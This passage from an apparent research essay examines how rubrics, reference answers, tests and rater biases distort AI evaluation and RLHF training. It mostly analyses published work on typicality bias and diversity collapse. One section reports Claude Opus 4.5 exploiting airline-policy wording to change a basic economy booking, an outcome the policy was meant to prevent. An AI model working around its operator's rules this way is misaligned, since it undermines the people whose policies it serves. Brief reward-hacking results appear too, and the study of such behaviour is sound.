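University teachers have the same difficulty. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argued that a marker's overall judgement can differ from the grade that the listed criteria produce. On seeing the work, the marker may find that an unlisted quality matters. Sadler didn't measure how often this happens, but his argument suggests that longer lists would not fully solve the problem.

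### Comparison with one reference answer

Instead of a rubric, a rater may receive a reference answer and judge how well another answer matches it. Machine translation researchers have studied this practice because it lets people judge a translation without knowing the original language.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes the score. They took 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each with four professional human translations. Four groups of five native English speakers, all translators or researchers in related subjects, rated all 100 machine translations, with each group using a different human translation as its reference. The raters judged how much of the reference's meaning appeared in the machine translation, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

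One machine translation read, "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average score of 3.4. Those whose reference was "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0. Across all 100 sentences, the group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

Some of that range could come from the raters, since one group of five may have been stricter than another. Fomicheva and Specia therefore compared how well pairs of raters agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, pairs with the same reference scored 0.373 and pairs with different references scored 0.330. The difference was small but statistically significant. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing pairs from the same 20 people, so it may partly reflect who was in each group. They also chose sentences for which the machine translation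 resembled some references much more than others, which probably made the effect larger than usual.

The raters may also have correctly answered the question they were asked. They could not see the Chinese, and one reference, "However, not everything is up to you to decide," made a weaker claim than the machine translation. A rater who noticed the difference was right to lower the score. The mistake is to then treat resemblance to the reference as a measure of translation quality.

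Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed the finding in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They collected quality-controlled ratings from crowd raters and found no significant evidence that the reference biased them.

A larger comparison supports the original finding, though less directly. In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) used nine systems' translations of 603 sentences from recorded talks. Professional translators corrected each translation against the original to show how much editing it needed. Linguists also scored the translations, both against the original and against an independent reference. The scores against the original matched the amount of editing more closely. The scores against the reference were more closely related to how far the wording differed from that reference,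 although this relationship was weak.

The same study shows how much a mechanical comparison can penalize different wording. For translations from Dutch to German, it took about 66 edits per 100 words to turn the machine's version into the independent reference, but only about 30 to turn it into the translators' correction of that version, and 24 to reach the closest of the nine corrected versions. More than half of the apparent errors were therefore differences that a professional had seen no need to correct. The translators started from the machine's wording and may have let some awkward phrases stand, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

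In the 2020 translation competition, the official crowd raters for Chinese to English compared each translation with a human reference, as Freitag and colleagues report. Professionals preferred one of the ordinary human translations to every machine translation, but it came last of the nine that received official scores. The reference can't fully explain this result, because other crowd raters, who could see the Chinese original, placed the same translation seventh. Professionals who marked individual errors had to identify a fault before taking off points, which Freitag and colleagues think helped protect free translations.

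These studies leave little doubt that word-by-word comparison with one reference penalizes valid alternatives. It is less certain that human raters penalize them too, and the size of any effect probably depends on how free raters are to accept a different version.

### Programs that fail a test written for another fix

Tests check what a program does, which can make them seem like ideal criteria, but people often write them to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often such tests were flawed in a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models.

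Each problem came from a real bug in public software. The model was given a description of the bug and the program before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeded only if its repair passed every test, including those that accompanied the original programmer's fix. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any flaw they found in it.

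The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI's summary groups all of these together as cases in which the tests reject correct solutions.

The first group, about 49 problems, most closely resembles the rubric for the shop's program. In one, the task was to make a diagramming tool show certain information about types. The original programmer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests tried to load a function with that name. The task description didn't mention the name, so a model could solve the problem with a differently named function and fail before the tests checked anything.

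OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems had no such faults, the 49 would make up almost 10% of the 500. These faults remained even though three expert engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests.

Such tests also favour a model that can reproduce the original repair from its training. One problem required an `edit_only` setting, which the description did not clearly ask for. When GPT-5.2 solved the problem, its written reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared in a particular version of the software. A model that worked out its own repair would have had no reason to include the setting. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, partly because they had details missing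 from the descriptions.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken, and overly strict tests are again one of the main causes. According to the audit, the tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm a specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

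Some of the tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete repairs pass. A rubric that rewards results instead of steps therefore depends on thorough tests. The results-based rubric above gives six of its ten points for passing all tests, so if the tests for the shop's program never create an order with a blank address, the faulty patch would earn those six points too.

### An airline booking that the benchmark's authors did not expect

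A second case involves a rule about what the model should achieve. In one benchmark, a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline that does not allow changes to basic economy bookings. When a customer asked for such a change, the benchmark treated refusal as the correct response. But the airline's policy let any passenger change cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights.

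Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution insightful and legitimate, and says it counted as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The model's system card, a longer technical document from Anthropic, is less favourable. It says the model followed the policy's wording but reached an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. It also describes a second route, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one.

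Whether the upgrade was an unusual but valid solution depends on what the airline wanted. If the ban existed to make passengers pay more for flexibility, the upgrade served that purpose, because the customer paid for a better cabin. If the airline wanted to stop these changes altogether, the model should have refused. Raters cannot settle this with a fixed rubric, and the model's developer cannot settle it either, because it has an interest in presenting a low score as creativity. When Anthropic made the policy's purpose explicit, the model stopped using the loopholes.

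The original criteria had apparently also hidden a large difference between two models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed other faults at the same time, so the loopholes account for an unknown part of the change.

The programming tests and the airline benchmark were scored automatically, so they show what happens to an unforeseen answer under fixed criteria but are not evidence of how human raters judge one. A human rater might have noticed that the model had found another way to do the task and given it credit, or followed the rubric and marked it as a failure.

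### What raters gain from a rubric

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use rubrics. Without one, each rater decides what matters, and may decide differently from one answer to the next. A shared rubric gets raters to look for the same things and can direct their attention to substance. The crowd raters who missed factual errors in confident answers might have caught more of them if a criterion had named the fact to check. A rater who has to record whether a program passes its tests has less opportunity to reward it for a polished explanation.

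In the translation experiment, raters who shared a reference agreed with one another slightly more (0.373) than bilingual raters who worked from the original Chinese (0.336). This hints that a shared reference makes scores more consistent, but the raters agreed partly because they were all comparing translations with the same reference sentence. Raters who all took four points off the restructuring would agree perfectly, but their scores would still be wrong.

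The specialists who judged AI-generated product ideas shared a rubric but still disagreed about which ideas were technically feasible. A criterion such as "is feasible" leaves the hard part of the judgement to the rater. More precise wording would be easier to apply consistently, but it usually describes particular solutions, so it can penalize approaches that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric.

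The form of the task can also affect which answers raters disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two tasks. In one, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or said neither was better. Two students judged each pair, and the same students did both tasks at different times.

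The students agreed about equally well in the two formats (0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons, on the same kind of scale as before), but they disagreed about different items. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice in 60% of cases and was the opposite in 12%.

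Some of those reversals would probably have occurred even if the students had repeated the same task, but the study did not test this. The students also received deliberately general instructions about quality, so the study compared two formats without a rubric. Its results make it plausible that adding a rubric would change which pairs raters disagree on, but they don't show that it would favour conventional answers. They also mean that a developer who uses rater disagreement to find contested answers may find different ones with a different rating form. For example, raters might disagree about the restructuring when they compare it directly with the patch, but agree when they score it against a list that clearly gives it 6.

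### Rubrics that supply the reward in training

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them. Usually, each prompt has its own rubric, a second AI model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the resulting score is used as the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can verify the whole answer. Human raters no longer judge individual answers, so people influence training mostly by choosing the criteria.

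For HealthBench, an evaluation that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Doctors are well placed to know what a good answer should include, and negative criteria let them penalize dangerous advice even when the rest of the answer reads well. But an answer can gain points only by meeting a listed criterion, so raising a useful possibility that the doctors did not think of leaves its score unchanged.

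Other projects have AI models write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues generated them with the help of reference answers and trained a model on the scores. The trained model did better on HealthBench than one trained on an AI judge's overall rating of each answer. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from rubrics. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it would not show whether the training had discouraged good answers that no rubric covered.

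A reference answer can influence a rubric even if the judge never sees it. Katya, the Mercor contractor, first wrote an ideal answer and then listed what made it ideal. A rubric writer who did this for the shop's program, using the standard patch as the ideal answer, would probably list "adds an input check". The writer could avoid penalizing other repairs by asking whether a repair could work without each item, but would have to imagine such repairs to answer.

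Whether an unlisted merit can count depends partly on how the judge produces the score. If the judge checks each criterion separately and a program adds the points, there is nowhere to record such a merit. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This judge could, in principle, credit the restructuring for preventing the same fault elsewhere, but its own preferences could also lead it to mark the restructuring down for looking strange.

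Some later methods add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a model to compare pairs of answers and turn the differences it finds into new criteria. Once a restructured answer appeared, the rubric could gain an item for preventing the fault throughout the program, but only if the model counted this as an advantage. A model biased toward conventional repairs might instead add a criterion for keeping the change small, and the restructured answer would lose points for that too.

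## How biased labels change the trained model

A developer who doubts one rater's label can ask several raters and keep the majority's choice. This removes many random slips, but it strengthens a lean that the raters share. Suppose the patch and the restructuring are equally good, and each of five raters independently picks the patch with probability 0.6. The majority picks the patch whenever three, four or five of them do:

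0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

The majority picks the patch 85% of the time with 25 such raters and 98% of the time with 101. For the same reason, majority voting helps when raters lean toward the better answer.

Voting also changes what the reward model learns. If the developer keeps all five labels, the patch wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry rule puts it 0.41 units of reward ahead. Keeping only the majority label raises the patch's win rate to 68% and the gap to 0.77. *Bridging the Gap* points out that even unbiased raters can all make the same mistake, because vague instructions can lead them to evaluate a slightly different task from the one the developer had in mind.

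### Typicality bias as part of the reward

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offer the most explicit account of how a lean in the labels could reach a model's answers. They split the reward that raters' choices imply into two parts:

reward = true utility + α × log(probability of the answer under a base model)

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives higher probability to wording that resembles what people usually write. The number α measures typicality bias, which is how much raters reward an answer for being typical, apart from how good it is. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

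To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used their 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry rule to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so these positive estimates are very unlikely to be due to chance.

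With the Llama model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

### How training sharpens the base model's habits

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from the base model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can no longer improve the total, which requires that for every answer:

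log(new probability) = log(base probability) + reward/β + constant

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing the reward with the two parts above gives:

log(new probability) = (1 + α/β) × log(base probability) + true utility/β + constant

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the multiplier into a power:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true utility/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

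When several answers have the same true utility, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Without typicality bias (α = 0), γ is 1 and the answers keep their base proportions. With any positive α, γ exceeds 1 and probability moves toward the answer that was already most common.

Suppose the base model fixes the shop's program with the standard patch 60% of the time, a less common patch 30% of the time and the restructuring 10% of the time, and all three fixes are equally good. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the second row of the table.

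| γ | Standard patch | Less common patch | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

A restructuring that is better than the patch can regain some of this. The base model produces it a sixth as often, so the bias lowers its reward by α × ln 6 units relative to the patch. If α is 0.5, the restructuring must be 0.9 units better than the patch to keep its original odds against it. Fair raters would choose an answer that much better 71% of the time.

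The measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For 200-token answers, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With a β of 0.1, γ would then be about 1.03, rather than the 6.7 that the unconverted 0.57 would give. An exponent so close to 1 can still matter, because the probabilities of long answers differ by enormous factors. If two such answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, the bias multiplies the odds of the more typical one by about 1.8. The derivation therefore supports the direction of the change, but the sizes in the table are only illustrative.

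The formula also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a parallel analysis of why models trained on human feedback tend to agree with users, makes the same assumption and also assumes unlimited data for the reward model. It acknowledges that limited models and imperfect optimization could alter the predicted effect. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize its result, a small amount of training moves a model toward a behaviour if answers showing that behaviour earn a higher average reward than other answers. By that condition, a typicality bias need not make a model more conventional overall, because the conventional answers to some kind of prompt could still earn a lower average reward if they also tended to contain more errors that raters notice.

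*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a model to follow instructions that a program could check, and added a bonus for predictable text, measured by the answer's likelihood under the original model. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, raising the probability of a typical token from about 22% to 51%. Rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict.

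This shows that a reward for typicality can damage a model that optimizes it hard. Human labels would probably not take a model so far, because raters, unlike the bonus, would notice the repetition and mark it down.

### What the HelpSteer test leaves open

The correctness ratings come from the same kind of rater as the helpfulness ratings, so they may share the bias. If typical answers seem more correct than they are, then when two answers have equal correctness ratings, the more typical one is actually less correct. The test would then understate typicality bias. But if typical answers are also clearer, that would make the test overstate the bias, because the correctness ratings would not capture clarity. The data cannot show which error is larger.

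Typicality is hard to separate from quality, even deliberately. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, two researchers tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the randomness of the model's word choices made stories less predictable, but one of them contradicted itself about whether a river existed. Choosing naturally unpredictable stories also turned up broken ones. When the researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight pairs and four were deliberately extreme, but it shows how a rater with good taste could produce a positive α.

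The test also did not vary raters' time or expertise, so it cannot show whether hurried or non-expert raters have a larger α than others.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in four more datasets, using 2,500 preference pairs from each and five smaller base models. They counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with the 50% expected if there were no association. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for rates at least about two points above 50%. The lowest rate is therefore inconclusive, but the others are also above 50%.

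These results are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test because most of the datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may be more probable simply because they are correct. Also, GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, and another mixes sources. Results differed between the two datasets labelled by people, at 52% to 56% for summaries of online posts and 56% to 61% for a later version of HelpSteer. The GPT-4 labels gave 58% to 60%, so human psychology isn't needed to produce the association.

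### When the reward model exaggerates a preference

In practice, a reward model may exaggerate the patterns in its labels, although the derivation assumes it copies them faithfully. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined four reward models trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, the preferred answer was the structured one in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer used lists or similar structure, and the one with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one used jargon.

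The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one of five features at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For 100 pairs per feature, three people chose the better version, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' scores. On average across the five features, the amount of the feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the scores and −0.12 with the people's choices. The scores conflicted with the majority's choice on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, which people also liked.

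Part of this gap would appear even if a reward model had learned the labels perfectly. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.18, but a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so the version with jargon would score higher in every pair where nothing else differed. A training method that rewards answers in proportion to their scores would give jargon only a small advantage in those pairs, while one that keeps only the highest-scoring answer would choose jargon every time.

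The comparison has other weaknesses. The people who judged the rewritten pairs did not label the training data, and a feature may stand out more when everything else stays the same. The study also did not compare familiar approaches with unusual ones. If a reward model can turn a 54% lean toward jargon into a consistent preference, it could presumably do the same with a 60% lean toward patches, but this is an inference.

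Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, come closer to measuring familiarity. They tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking, on 4,800 answers. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the others, and correlated this with the reward. In absolute value, the correlations averaged only about 0.1, although each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models.

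Those figures measure sensitivity to the style of particular language models. The researchers subtracted what the other models found predictable, which removed most of the general typicality that α is meant to capture. Some of the correlations were also negative, so a familiar style could lower the reward. The study gives firmer evidence about confident wording, which also sways crowd raters. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the reward models' accuracy in ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

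Developers also use general language models as judges, and if these models learned to prefer predictable text in training, they could pass that preference on. The main experiment in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether the preference grew during training in two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models judged pairs of stories written by the other family. The estimated growth in preference for the more predictable story was less than one percentage point for every trained judge. With only ten writing prompts, the study could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

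That result is compatible with typicality bias in human labels, because these judges were not reward models fitted to such labels. But it is evidence against the idea that a model that learns to write predictably will automatically reward predictable writing in others. The judges developed different faults. For example, when asked which text was more "creative", one trained judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

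### Where the variety goes

If training strengthens the base model's tendencies, trained models should give less varied answers than base models, and they usually do. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about cars five times and got the same joke about a flat tyre each time. But other parts of training can also reduce variety, including some that come before any preference labels.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions and training data. The Think and Instruct lines both imitated example answers first, then learned from preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to practise tasks with checkable results. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers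 generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Line | Change after example answers | Change after preference pairs | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Most of Think's loss of variety came from imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models, before any training on preference pairs. Instruct started from the Think model after that first stage and recovered some variety by training on examples from more sources. The preference pairs were largely synthetic, so human raters' taste can explain little of the loss directly. Their taste might have contributed indirectly, since the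 models that wrote the examples may have been trained on human preferences.

Losing some of this variety did no harm, because many of the base model's answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of short Python tasks, so most of the lost variety there was among failed programs. On tasks that asked for a particular format, 83% remained. The trade-off is harder for stories, which became much more alike, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

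Different models lose variety at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preference pairs reduced it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* examined two model families and found that stories became up to 25% less surprising per token to an outside model, with almost all of the change coming from training on example answers. These studies used different models and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict, but together they rule out preference labels as the only cause of the lost variety.

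Narrow training examples are a strong rival to biased labels as an explanation for why trained models give less varied answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but instruction-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones as their size increased. In the researchers' own training runs, variety also fell as they added examples and as the model fitted them more closely. They conclude that the model was learning the narrow range of subjects in its examples while learning to follow instructions.

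Training on a broad range of examples should restore variety if narrow examples reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this on survey answers and on programs that people had written for the same coding problems. Before training, two programs from the same model were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar as two human solutions, so some models were too repetitive and others too varied. Training on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level. With enough examples, a model could therefore learn to restructure code about as often as programmers do.

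This finding is compatible with typicality bias. It concerns how a model's variety departs from its target when the model has too few examples, an error that more examples reduce. Collecting more labels does not remove a bias in preference data, so a developer could start with a model as varied as human programmers and still make it less varied during preference training.

Reinforcement learning may narrow a model's outputs even if the reward doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward causes this narrowing, and that the penalty for moving away from the base model only limits it. In principle, a pass/fail reward should keep valid answers in the same proportions as in the base model, since they all earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026)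 trained very simple language models with such a reward, from eight random starting points. When the penalty was weak, an average of 99.6% of their outputs became valid, but variety fell almost to nothing. This may be partly because the models were too simple to represent every mixture of valid outputs.

Human typicality bias is therefore one of several plausible causes, and how much it contributes is unknown. To measure its effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with labels from hurried non-experts and the other with labels from experts who had tested the answers. If the first copy produced fewer valid unusual solutions, the labels would be responsible, because everything else would be the same.

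### Agents that take an unexpected route

Nearly everything said about this bias in agents is still inference. An agent that repairs the shop's program makes a series of choices, and an unusual solution may need several unusual choices in a row. Suppose the restructuring takes three, each with one conventional alternative, and the base model makes each unusual choice 30% of the time. It then completes the restructuring in 2.7% of attempts, or about 1 in 37. If γ is 2 and every route is equally useful, the chance of each unusual choice falls to 15.5%, and the agent completes the restructuring in about 1 in 270 attempts.

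This matters most if the agent later learns from its own attempts, because reinforcement learning can strengthen an approach only after the agent has tried it. In 100 attempts, the base model would have a 94% chance of completing the restructuring at least once, but the sharpened model would have only a 31% chance. Even with a test that accepts both repairs, the sharpened model would often produce no restructuring to reward. Zhang and colleagues make the related suggestion that more varied answers could help a model explore less probable but possibly correct solutions during reinforcement learning, but they leave this for future work.

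The Olmo 3 results suggest that training on checkable tasks does not always have this effect. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, and the Think model regained a little in its last stage. On school mathematics problems, however, the same kind of training reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the most common correct strategy. These figures all come from the final answers of 7-billion-parameter models, so they do not show which routes a much larger agent would take through a long task.

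Human labels can still influence an agent whose reward comes mainly from tests. A developer may start from a model already trained with RLHF, or use a reward model to judge qualities the tests don't cover, such as whether the changes are easy to follow. If two patches pass every test but the reward model scores one 0.4 units higher because it looks familiar, that patch earns more reward.

Some developers may want that preference. An agent that takes the expected route is easier to supervise, and an unexpected route may be one the user would have forbidden, as the airline in the booking benchmark perhaps would have. But how typical a route is doesn't reliably indicate whether it is allowed. If an allowed restructuring and a forbidden shortcut are equally improbable under the base model, a reward for typical answers makes both less likely.

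## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

### Longer limits and hourly pay

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. In the checking model, enough extra time changed both raters' choices. Extending the limit for every pair would waste money, because many pairs include an answer that is obviously wrong. With a flexible limit, a rater could ask for more time when she has found no fault in an answer but still can't tell whether it works.

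Paying per label discourages raters from spending longer on each one, since every extra minute lowers their hourly earnings. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups working for IBM. Seven in-house workers earned an hourly wage, and 40 people at an outside company earned a fee for each accepted item. Both groups wrote test conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents, reading passages and correcting the chatbot's replies. The in-house workers took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation and the outside workers 30 to 45. Reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house conversations and 69% of the outside ones.

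The 69% leaves out 309 of the 800 outside conversations, which the outside company had already rejected. If we include those, about 42% passed. At the midpoints of the reported times, the outside workers then spent nearly 90 minutes per accepted conversation, compared with 78 for the in-house workers. So although the in-house workers were slower on each conversation, they took no more time per accepted one. Their work could still cost the developer more, because workers paid per accepted item earn nothing for rejected work.

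The study can't show how much of the difference came from pay, because the in-house workers could also talk directly to the researchers, most had more experience, and in-house workers did the reviewing. Writing a conversation is also a different task from judging an answer.

A developer could instead pay a bonus for careful work, but it would need a way to measure care. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods, one of which has an expert inspect a sample of the rater's labels. On three of the four preference datasets, the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful rater from a careless one, because most of the pairs were close calls. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, and add that a developer who could afford that much inspection could hire the experts to do the labelling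 instead.

The other method gives the rater some pairs twice and checks whether she agrees with herself. Liu and colleagues assume that she considers a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If even a careful rater is undecided on a share δ of pairs, then:

chance of giving the same label twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats her label 95% of the time, and a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats hers 86% of the time.

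This method would not detect conventionality bias. A rater who picks whichever repair she recognizes, without reading further, would agree with herself almost every time and earn the full bonus, because the formula is based on the assumption that careless labels are random.

Removing inconsistent labels could make the bias worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The researchers then excluded weak preferences from their tests as unreliable. If a developer did the same with comparisons of the two repairs, it would discard labels from raters who saw little difference and keep those from raters who strongly preferred the patch.

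### Response time as a signal

Developers can record how long each choice takes at almost no cost. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this to estimate how strong a preference is. In their model, evidence builds up at a rate u, the difference in value between the options, with random noise added. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold a. This gives:

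P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2au)

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry rule on a different scale. If a is 1, raters choose option A 98% of the time when u is 2 and 99.97% of the time when u is 4, so the choices alone barely distinguish the two cases. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25.

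Li and colleagues estimate u/a by counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average response time. In simulations built from three datasets of human decisions, using response times along with choices identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak.

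However, this method could exaggerate the bias when answers are familiar. Suppose raters choose the patch in 60% of comparisons, for an average choice of 0.2. If they take one unit of time on average, the estimated difference is 0.2. If they recognize the patch at once and decide in half the time, the estimate doubles to 0.4, even though they choose the patch just as often. In the experiments with disease names, people took longer to choose the name they did not recognize, which suggests that this could happen.

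In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the approach to reward models and tested it on synthetic data and image preferences. They note that in language tasks, the time a person needs to read the options, which is part of the response time, may depend on the text.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that uses raters' response times. On simulated data, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The paper also tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowd workers, and compared times only within each rater's work so that differences in speed between raters would not matter. The real times did not help, perhaps because the raters also had to answer other questions and explain their choices.

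Using agreement among each pair's four raters to measure preference strength worked better, raising accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points. But if all four favour the patch because it is familiar, this method counts their shared bias as a strong preference.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a reward model could use response times to adapt to different types of rater. But the standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

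A safer use of rating times is to flag labels submitted too quickly. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, so a rater who submits a label after one minute can't have read both in full. The developer could send every such pair to a second rater, whichever answer won.

### What expert judgement costs

Simple judgements by non-experts can be very cheap. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), researchers paid students 18 yuan, about $2.60, for each accepted survey. Each survey required three choices about each of 20 records of an agent's work, so one choice cost about 4 cents.

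Careful review costs far more. IBM's in-house workers needed 30 to 45 minutes to review one conversation. At GlobalLogic's 2025 starting rates of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters, a 45-minute review would cost $12 or $15.75 in wages alone.

An expert can still cost less than a non-expert. In the checking model, an expert paid $21 an hour needs four minutes, which costs $1.40, while a non-expert paid $16 an hour needs ten minutes, which costs $2.67. The expert costs less as long as her hourly pay is under 2.5 times the non-expert's, but a doctor or senior programmer may well earn more than that.

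Expert raters have an advantage only in subjects they know, so raters also need a way to decline unfamiliar ones. Google's raters lost that option in December 2024. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. Some raters who now default to the familiar answer would presumably use such an option. Raters who lose their fee when they decline have a reason to guess, but paying them in full gives them a reason to decline difficult work. A developer could pay for declined pairs and look into raters who decline far more often than others with the same background.

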